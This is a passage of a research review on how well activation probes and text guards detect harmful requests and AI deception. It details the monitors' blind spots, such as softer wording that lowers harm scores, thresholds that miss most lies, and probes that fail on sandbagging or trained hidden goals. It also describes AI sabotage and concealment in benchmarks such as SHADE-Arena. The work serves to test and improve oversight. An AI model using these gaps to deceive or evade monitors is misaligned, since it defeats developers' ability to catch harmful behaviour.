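The gap persists across thresholds and probe designs. With the false positive rate raised to 10%, the probes still caught refused requests 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as answered ones, and each missed more than a quarter of the 344 requests that Gemma answers only when they are worded more softly. Four other probe designs showed the same pattern, and one that averages over the request's tokens caught 7% of the answered indirect requests. When Karne set the thresholds using harmless prompts from a different collection of conversations,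 the thresholds had to be stricter. The ratio of recall on refused requests to recall on answered ones then rose from 3.2 to 8.1 for the linear probe and to 11.3 for the attention probe.

The refused and answered requests in the table are different requests, so the answered ones could be less severe. Karne split the text guards' results into eight categories of harm and found a gap in every one, but requests can also differ in severity within a category. Comparing the three wordings avoids this problem because the same 647 requests appear in each. Length doesn't explain the differences between wordings, since the direct versions are the shortest but the probes' recall on them is between that on the blunt and indirect versions.

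The probe results come from one model, because Karne tested only the text guards on Qwen3-32B. That model answered even more of the indirect requests, 482 of the 647. Three of the four guards again caught refused indirect requests more often than answered ones, and the fourth caught both about equally often.

### Why softer wording lowers the score

Karne measured how far each request's activations lie along the direction from harmless to harmful prompts, to see why the model and the monitors fail on the same requests. This "harm reading" is the number of standard deviations above or below the average reading for WildChat prompts.

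Latent Guard flags a request when its reading exceeds +2.1. Blunt requests that Gemma refuses average +4.9. Indirect requests average +3.1 when Gemma refuses them and +1.2 when it answers them. For the 344 requests that Gemma refuses in blunt wording but answers in softer wording, the softer version's reading is lower by an average of 3.8. A drop of that size takes a blunt request from +5 to +1.2, which still indicates more harm than an average prompt but is too low for Latent Guard to flag.

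A similar reading for refusal also falls. So the rewording that leads the model to answer also weakens the signal a probe depends on. A second monitor helps little if its score falls on the same requests. A later section covers this problem.

Dependence on explicitness differs from reliance on trigger words, the weakness that Wang and colleagues found. Explicitness is how openly the whole request states its aim, and a request can be indirect without avoiding any particular word. In practice the two overlap, because Karne's instructions for writing the indirect versions also ruled out openly harmful vocabulary.

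### Pushing a guard's activations towards blunt wording

These results show that harm readings and wording change together, but not that explicitness itself affects a monitor's verdict. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs and observing how the output changes. Half of the requests served to calculate the average shift in the guard's activations from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne then added this shift to the activations for the other half, using only indirect requests that Gemma answers:

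new activation = old activation + α × average shift

The text of the requests stayed the same. At α = 1, the push equals the average difference between indirect and blunt requests. Without the push, the guard flagged 26% of these requests.

| Direction of the push | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 40% | 57% | 85% |
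| Indirect to blunt, from harmless prompts | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random, of equal size | 28% | 28% | 26% |

Karne calculated the direction in the third row from indirect and blunt versions of 450 harmless prompts, so it contains no difference in harmfulness, yet it makes the guard flag nearly everything. The second row suggests that explicitness affects the verdict partly through the guard's harm direction and partly in other ways.

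The test used only one text guard and one kind of push, applied to eight layers at once. Removing a single harm direction doesn't remove all information about harm, which may lie along several directions. Karne did not steer any probe or the activations that a probe reads, and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it. For probes, the evidence for the explanation is that their recall and the model's harm reading both fall as the wording softens.

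### The earlier claim that harm and refusal are separate

Zhao and colleagues had argued that a model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a monitor that reads this representation could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues examined activations at the last token of the user's request and, a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed template that chat software adds before the model replies. They compared harmful requests that the model answered with harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. The answered harmful requests resembled the refused harmful ones at the end of the request, but resembled the answered harmless ones at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

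Zhao and colleagues also steered the model while asking it whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the allowed answers. When they pushed a harmless request along the harm direction, the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". This suggests that only the harm direction changes the model's assessment of the request. But a reader of the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may mostly produce words of refusal, whose form depends on the context. If so, pushing along it favours "No" here however the model assesses the request.

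Latent Guard puts the harm signal to use. At the last token of the request, it calculates

score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the harmless average

and averages the result over layers. If the cosine similarities are 0.60 and 0.55, the score is +0.05, and any score of zero or above counts as harmful. On requests that used persuasion to get around the safety training of Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%.

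### A judgment of the request or a plan to refuse

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this idea on 15 open models. They used 38 activation readers, which combine different scoring methods, training sets and the two positions. They describe any reader's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

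The model's judgment of whether a request is harmful depends on what the request asks for, and its plan is its tendency to refuse. A monitor whose score gives the plan a large weight b can perform well on ordinary tests, because models refuse most plainly harmful requests. But when a persuasive framing makes the model willing to answer a harmful request, the score falls, so the monitor can't act as an independent check on the model.

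The values of a and b can't be calculated from the scores, since the judgment and the plan both depend on the same request. Mishra and colleagues instead use prompts on which two models disagree. For models A and B, they take the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. They calculate the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, do the same for B, and combine the two:

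disagreement statistic = AUROC for A + AUROC for B − 1

Suppose A refuses prompts 1 and 2 and B refuses prompts 3 and 4. The table gives two sets of invented scores.

| Prompt | Refused by | Same score in both models | A's score, if it follows A's plan | B's score, if it follows B's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

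When both models have the same scores, the prompts A refuses score higher than the ones it answers in three of the four pairs, so A's AUROC is 0.75. B refuses the prompts A answers and answers the ones A refuses, so its AUROC is 0.25. The statistic is 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 = 0, as it is for any score the models share. In the last two columns, the AUROCs are 1 and 0.75, so the statistic is 0.75. A positive value means that each model's score follows its own refusals.

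The median over pairs of models was 0.04 for Latent Guard at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. It was 0.45 for the probability that the reply begins with a typical refusal word, which is nearly a pure measure of the plan. These results support the difference between the two positions that Zhao and colleagues reported. But the test can't detect a plan that all the models share, so a value near zero doesn't prove that a score is purely a judgment.

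### Comparison with the model's own refusals

A useful monitor should catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Mishra and colleagues compared monitoring with refusal on 2,248 reworded prompts. The 1,712 harmful ones use slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreaks. The 536 harmless ones either use the same jailbreak tactics or contain alarming words, as in a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination".

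For a fair comparison, the researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The median model refused 4.5% of them, or about 24 prompts. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 22.5% |
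| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard caught 44% of harmful prompts when it read the activations just before the reply, while the models refused 32%. It did clearly better than refusal in 12 models and clearly worse in none, though the median gain within a model was only 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than refusal did when it read the activations at the end of the request, where Zhao and colleagues placed it.

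The gain can be split into what the monitor adds on answered prompts and what it loses on refused ones. Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 18% of the harmful prompts that the model answered and 94% of those it refused. With these medians,

gain = 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06 = 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10

All of the monitor's gain comes from prompts that count as answered, and this label is unreliable. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases. Much of the gain may therefore consist of near-refusals that the list missed, although the monitor also flagged some prompts that the model fully complied with. Karne's labels are more reliable here,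 because a language model judged what each response contained.

The results across all 38 readers also suggest that the gain comes from the plan. On the reworded prompts, every reader with a disagreement statistic of 0.25 or more beat refusal, by a median of 4 to 10 points. Readers at 0.18 or below gained at most 3 points, and no reader had a statistic between 0.18 and 0.25. Training a linear probe on more harm labels removed its gain, as expected if the useful signal is the plan. Just before the reply, a probe trained on 100 examples of each class beat refusal by 8.2 points, while one trained on 2,000 of each followed the plan less closely and did 2.5 points worse than refusal.

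For each of the three models that Mishra and colleagues examined closely, between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasively framed requests received an answer and triggered no alarm from Llama Guard 3 or from Latent Guard at either position.

### A word-count classifier ranks harm better

The word-count classifier in the table has no access to the model. It uses only the words and pairs of adjacent words in a prompt, with more weight on rarer ones. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones better than the original Latent Guard did for all 15 models, with a median AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.62. The classifier was trained on 2,000 examples of each class and the original Latent Guard on 100, but Latent Guard reached only 0.65 when trained on the same 2,000.

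Latent Guard's score at the end of the request isn't evidence of a deeper understanding of harm, because a method that merely associates words with labels does better. This doesn't show that the activations contain only word counts, since a linear probe at the same position reached 0.81. Comparing a request with two averages discards much of the available information. But the sentence-embedding classifier, which uses a small general-purpose text model, reached 0.79 with the same examples, so most of what the probe used is also available from the text.

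The probe had a clear advantage on persuasively framed requests, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and it was better in every model. It was also much less affected by alarming words in harmless prompts than the text classifiers trained on the same data. However, at a threshold set on those prompts alone, it flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that used jailbreak tactics.

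### How much of the earlier claim survives

The finding that harm and refusal signals differ by position is well supported. Mishra and colleagues confirmed it in more models and with a stricter test. Karne's results are also compatible with it, since the harmful requests that Gemma answered still had a higher harm reading than ordinary prompts.

There is less support for the claim that the harm signal is more robust than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that the harm signal stayed high only for some jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) reports that attacks affect the two signals differently. DAN, which asks the model to play an AI without rules, lowered the refusal signal in the prompt but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, lowered the harm signal instead. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, lowered both, so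 its prompts looked much like harmless ones. Once the model began its answer, both signals returned strongly for DAN and PAIR, so a monitor that reads the answer might detect them.

Latent Guard's apparent advantage over text guards depends largely on thresholds. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using plain harmless prompts, a linear probe at the end of the request flagged 72% of the persuasively framed and 79% of the jailbroken harmful prompts that the model had answered. This fits the original impression that the harm signal survives a jailbreak, but the same threshold flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts. Persuasive framing barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but it pushed most of their scores below the guard's normal threshold. This may account for much of its 17.8% accuracy in the original comparison.

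Schwarz found that probes do much worse when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, and this also holds across languages. According to *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), performance drops most in languages with little training data, even though harm probes appear to transfer almost perfectly to those languages in tests with obviously harmless prompts.

Mishra and colleagues tested only simple probes at two positions. A probe that combines many tokens might detect a judgment that theirs missed. However, Karne's attention probe, which reads the whole input, caught no more than 22% of answered indirect requests.

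### Training on matched wordings

Karne also tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Qwen3Guard on data from 450 of the 647 requests. The other 197 were the test set. After each run, Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on ordinary WildChat prompts.

The table compares the data mixes. The first results column gives recall on the 105 indirectly worded test requests that Gemma answers. The next two give false alarms on indirectly worded harmless prompts and on XSTest's dangerous-sounding questions. The last gives mean recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

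| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, XSTest | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
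| The same, plus hard harmless prompts from OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Three wordings on both sides, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

When only the harmful training prompts came in three wordings, recall rose to 98%, but the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm and flagged 16% of harmless indirect prompts. Giving harmless prompts the same three wordings nearly removed this side effect, because indirect wording no longer indicated the label in the training data. Recall was then 89%.

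The guard trained on reworded requests still raised false alarms on XSTest, but fewer than the guard trained on the original requests, so the rewording didn't cause them. Karne tried to reduce them by also training the guard on harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones. This barely helped on XSTest and cancelled the improvement on the 24 other sets. Recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 3.5%, below the original guard's 8%. OR-Bench prompts are indirect and touch on harmful subjects, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. When Karne added the OR-Bench prompts to the training mix without the reworded requests, recall on answered requests fell to 4%.

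In the last row, Karne added harmless requests containing harm words, again in three wordings, and penalised the guard for changing its original scores on harmless prompts. This halved the false alarms on XSTest to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%. Which mix is better depends on whether false alarms or missed harmful requests are worse for a particular service.

The rise from 24% to 89% was measured on requests that a language model had reworded in the same way as the training data. The rise from 44% to 55% on the 24 other sets better shows how much the method helps against unfamiliar attacks. Karne found a similar pattern with Llama Guard 3, whose recall rose from 5% to 91%, but it raised false alarms on 30% of XSTest.

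Karne did not try this training on any probe, and it might work less well on one. Fine-tuning changed the guard's own activations, and its harm readings for refused and answered requests became almost equal. Training a probe changes only how the probe weights the model's activations, not the activations themselves. The training would therefore work only if those activations still separate harmful aims from harmless ones when the wording is indirect.

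The closest test on probes used prompt injections. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, added two kinds of matched harmless example to the training data of linear probes for six open models. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and the other was harmless text in the injection's format. They also added attacks without that format, so the format alone would not indicate the label. With the same type of classifier, the median false-alarm rate on injection-free moments fell from 59% to 17% in applications seen in training. Recall on attacks that had fooled the agent rose from 91% to 95%.

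As in Karne's study, this is recall on the cases where the model fails, but here it is high. This may be partly because the benchmark reuses the same attacker accounts within each application, so a probe could recognise them. In new applications, the probes caught 82% of the successful attacks, up from 69%, but the results varied between models. At the default threshold, the share of unformatted attacks they caught fell from 89% to 58%.

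## Deception probes across different kinds of lie

A request for help with a crime is harmful whichever model receives it, but the same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Deception probes check a model's activations as it answers for signs that it believes something other than what it says, or that it intends to mislead. Some of these probes detect one kind of lie very well but miss nearly all lies of another kind.

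### Training on honest and dishonest instructions

Much of this research builds on a linear probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). Its training texts come in pairs that contain the same factual statement, for instance about the size of the blue whale. In one text, the statement follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's answer, so the model doesn't choose the words. The probe is trained to predict from the activations which instruction the model received.

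Training leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. A statement cut off at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probe can't learn to check facts and has to learn how the two instructions change the activations. The aim is to detect an intention to deceive.

The probe worked well in scenarios very unlike its training data. In one, the model plays a stock trader that acts on inside information and then hides this from its manager. In another, the model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on both.

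Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores an answer by averaging its token scores, but the code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold from the averages instead, recall on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

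### The same recipe on ten datasets

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained this kind of probe on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own answers. The mean AUROC was 0.689, with results ranging from near perfect to worse than guessing. The table shows five of the datasets, and those marked MASK come from a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie. The last column gives the best result from 16 probes trained with more specific instructions.

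| Dataset | What the model does | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Tries to convince a user of a false claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK disinformation | Writes disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK doubling down | Stands by a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | Does badly on a test on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK known facts | Lies about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
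| Mean of all ten | | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe gave a randomly chosen lie a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer only 37.4% of the time. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC on this dataset to 0.626, but it would also lower the AUROC on the Convincing Game from 0.984 to 0.016. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse the scores.

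One example suggests how the order can flip. The model had to play a Boeing spokesperson who protects the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model told the truth, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may react to an answer that is wrong for the role, which here called for lying to play down problems.

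The activations usually still contain the information that such a probe misses. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on labelled answers from the same dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) likewise warns that a score below chance doesn't by itself show that a model no longer represents the truth.

### Probes that follow obedience or likelihood

Honest answers also tend to follow the model's instructions and to be the answers the model was most likely to produce. A probe can learn either of these properties instead of honesty and still separate lies from honest answers in its training data.

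von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which these properties point the wrong way. In one, the model must answer an addition problem in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", obeys the format and the right answer, "(13)", breaks it, so a probe that tracks obedience will take the wrong answer for the honest one. In a second test, earlier examples reward false answers until a false answer becomes the likelier one. In a third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each of eight probes from earlier research failed at least one of the three.

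The researchers also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them given in the role of someone who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers both followed the instruction to play the role. That comparison is fairer because, when only the false answers follow a role-play instruction, a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction.

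A new linear probe did best on all these tests. Its training data consisted of elementary facts, including answers that conflict with the instructions, so following instructions no longer correlated with truth. Karne used the same remedy when rewording harmless requests along with harmful ones.

### One general probe or several specific ones

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%, leaving 23.6% unexplained. On Llama-3.3-70B, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor, and they tried only three layers on Gemma. Still, changing the facts made almost no difference,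 which fits the idea that the probe learns from the instructions and not from the content.

They then looked for better wording, first for a single probe to use on every dataset. The probe that did best on 150 labelled answers from three of the datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.721 across all ten, an improvement of 0.032. They also wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. Picking the best of these 16 probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, an improvement of 0.108 over the same baseline. Instructions about giving in to pressure worked best on MASK known facts, and instructions about concealment worked best on sandbagging.

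The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the same labels they then used to score it. Part of the gain is therefore luck. If all 16 probes had a true AUROC of 0.70 on some dataset and the measurements had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of them would still score about 0.75 on average. More importantly, a developer doesn't have labels for future lies and so can't tell which probe to use.

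Luck doesn't fully explain which probe does best on a dataset. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and tested all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% for a random choice. They then had a language model generate a test set for each kind of deception, so that the right probe was known in advance. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 sets but was among the top three on only eight. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies were all closely correlated, so these kinds of deception seem to look alike in the activations.

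A service could run all 16 probes and flag an answer if any of them fires. But if each probe had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 15% of honest answers would be flagged. The correlations between probes would lower this figure, but they would also mean that the extra probes catch fewer additional lies.

Training a single probe on better data gave mixed results. Cooney and colleagues retrained the original probe on varied instruction pairs from related work by Natarajan's group and tested it on prompted lies told for many reasons. Median balanced accuracy across at least 31 models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one model and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on another. These were general probes for a mixture of lies, so the result isn't evidence against matching a probe to a known kind of lie.

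### Recall on different kinds of lie

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) created *Liars' Bench* to compare detectors on varied lies that language models generated themselves. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four open models. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that probes trained on instruction pairs performed near chance on most of these datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

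In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report recall for four of the datasets. They trained probes on examples from a separate collection of lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, flagging any answer that scored above 0.5. The table gives results for a standard linear probe at two layers, one a fifth of the way through the model and the other two thirds of the way through.

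| Kind of lie | AUROC, early | AUROC, later | Recall, early | Recall, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself (Convincing Game) | 0.76 | 0.84 | 91% | 99% |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 8% | 10% |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 96% | 76% |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1% | 0% |

A monitor built from the later layer would catch 99% of the lies in the first row and none of those in the last. Even the high figures need care, because Moustafa and colleagues did not fix the false positive rate. Every flagged lie scores higher than every unflagged honest answer, so

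AUROC ≥ recall × (1 − false positive rate)

For wrong answers to hazardous questions, the probe at the later layer has a recall of 76% but an AUROC of 0.31. Together, these figures imply a false positive rate of at least 1 − 0.31 ÷ 0.76, or 59%. The recall is therefore not evidence of useful coverage, because the probe must also have flagged at least 59% of the honest answers.

Al Zami and colleagues fixed the false positive rate by setting a separate threshold for each dataset, so that 1% of its honest answers were flagged. This is more favourable to the detectors than using one threshold for all datasets. They tested six detectors on four models, and the highest share of lies any detector caught on any model was 47%.

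### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

The last row of the table covers cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that earlier tests showed it could answer correctly. The original *Liars' Bench* probe did equally badly here on Llama-3.3-70B, with an AUROC of 0.12.

The wording of the answers could explain this. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers claim knowledge. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that scored denials as more honest than other answers would therefore get 0.084. The probe's 0.12 is close to that, so it may have learned to score denials of knowledge as honest.

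Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe in the same way on a deeper layer. It ranked these lies well above the honest answers but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold. That threshold was set using answers to ordinary instructions, so the lies can score higher than the honest answers in their own dataset and still all fall below it.

A stricter test uses only answers with identical text. For Llama, "I do not know the answer." was a lie 78 times and true 112 times. To tell these apart, the researchers wrote 60 questions that the model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, and inserted the same denials after all of them. They subtracted the average activations for the unanswerable questions from those for the answerable ones and used the difference as a detector of hidden knowledge. It separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third,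 but failed on the fourth. So some models' activations differ between false and honest denials, though a probe trained on general dishonesty can miss the difference.

### Omission, fabrication and exaggeration

A model can also mislead by leaving something out or overstating it. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three. The best training data depended on the layer and the kind of lie being tested. At the early layer, training on exaggerations worked best for false claims about the model itself, fabrications for wrong answers to hazardous questions, and omissions for denials of hazardous knowledge. At the later layer, fabrications worked best for false claims about the model, and omissions for both kinds of hazardous question. For denials about the user's gender, using none of these examples worked better.

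The mixture was never the best choice, and at the early layer it was the worst. The training sample had only 1,000 examples, though, and Moustafa and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. They also varied only the training data and took all the test lies from *Liars' Bench*, so their results do not show how often a probe catches an omission.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports figures for omissions. Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a known fact and a question about it. In some, he instructed the model to fabricate an answer, omit the fact or be honest. In others, the model had only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged what it had done. Luikham trained probes to sort the answers into three classes and measured the share of each class that they sorted correctly.

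| Training data | Test data | Fabrications | Omissions | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16.4% | 39.3% | 99.5% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 92.5% | 77.1% | 94.5% |

Probes trained on instructed deception mostly failed to detect spontaneous deception, which is what a developer would want to catch when the model is in use. The probes correctly classified nearly all honest answers, so such a monitor would raise few false alarms and give the developer little reason to suspect that it was missing deception.

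These figures overstate the misses somewhat, because a fabrication that the probe labels an omission counts as an error, even though a monitor would still have flagged it. When Luikham asked only whether an answer was deceptive, the gap was much smaller. The best probe trained on instructed cases had a balanced accuracy of 0.893 on spontaneous ones, against 0.934 for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. The model rarely fabricated without being instructed to. The judge agreed with a human on only 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

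### Lies that a model learned in training

Developers worry most about a model that acquires an aim during training and conceals it. To study this, researchers fine-tune models to have a habit that the models deny when asked. These are called "model organisms". Cooney and colleagues made 13 from two Qwen models. One type assumes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender.

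The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies from the same two base models and 0.52 on the model organisms. If it flagged no honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught 4% of the lies. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was again that the threshold was set on ordinary answers.

The probe seems to miss this kind of lie whether the model was fine-tuned to tell it or only instructed to. When Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model the gender secret in its instructions, without fine-tuning, the probe's balanced accuracy was still 0.50. Fine-tuning does seem to matter for a second probe, which reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie in the last message?" That probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of 0.65 on the trained organisms.

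### A probe trained on 28 families of falsehood

The strongest evidence for a general probe comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, they released a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including ordinary chats, deception games, answers under pressure and false reports about tool use. They trained linear probes and several larger probes that combine many layers and tokens.

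Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. In testing, the researchers also add a question after the model's answer or action. They insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the reply and take the difference between the probe's two scores.

SHADE-Arena is a benchmark in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and sometimes also secretly pursues a harmful side task. On this benchmark, the best probe identified steps taken after the sabotage had begun with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar benchmark, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probe's advantage was larger at a strict threshold. When the agent was Qwen3.5-397B and the false positive rate was 1%, the best probe's detection rate for sabotage steps was 25 to 28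 percentage points higher than that of Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text.

The probes also did well on lies that nobody could detect from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, whether they had particular hidden goals. Some denials were true and others false. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails at mathematics. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest model.

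In the hidden-goal test, however, the probes did no better than a much simpler method, which was to calculate how likely each model organism was to admit to lying when asked. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the most elaborate probe.

On the three largest models, AUROC on SHADE-Arena rose as the training set grew from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, and it had not levelled off. Every training set drew on all 28 families, so the gain came mainly from more examples from the same families rather than from more kinds of lie.

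The definition behind these results covers only "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements the model believes are false, so it excludes statements that are true but misleading. For example, a user might ask whether a program passed its tests, and the model might reply that it passed all of yesterday's without mentioning that it failed today's. A probe could miss every such answer without lowering its measured recall, because none of them contains a knowing falsehood.

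### Whether the two findings conflict

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should match probes to particular kinds of deception, while Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on very different lies with one broad training set. Each of Natarajan and colleagues' probes was trained on only one pair of instructions and a few hundred short facts. Their results show that such narrow training leaves gaps, but don't rule out that a probe with better training data could work across many kinds of deception.

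*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) supports this reading with tests on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every dataset, but that doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind.

Two other differences probably helped Hollinsworth and colleagues. A follow-up question turns many kinds of misconduct into one kind of lie, a false answer about what the model has just done, so the probe may not need to detect sabotage and a hidden goal separately. Their best results also came from much larger models. All their probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family, and Natarajan and colleagues' main results come from a model with only nine billion parameters.

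One of the 28 training families is built from MASK, so Hollinsworth and colleagues did not test whether their probe could detect MASK's pressured lies without training on similar ones. More importantly for coverage, they set a separate threshold for each benchmark, using that benchmark's own harmless steps or honest answers. A monitor in use has one threshold, so their results don't show how many lies of each kind it would catch. The AUROC on the organisms with gender secrets and the one that fails at mathematics is enough to suggest that coverage would be uneven.

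Broad training data is therefore a better starting point than a single pair of instructions, though a specific probe still makes sense for a threat that a developer can describe in advance. With either approach, developers can't safely infer a probe's recall on one kind of lie from its recall on another.

### Why recall for deception is hard to measure

It can be hard to tell whether a probe has missed a lie, as another model organism shows. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free service. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%, but it caught only 2% of the denials when free users asked. This might be a large coverage gap, or the probe might have been right not to flag the denials to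 free users, because the model has no such goal when it serves them and the researchers suggest that it may then "believe" its denial.

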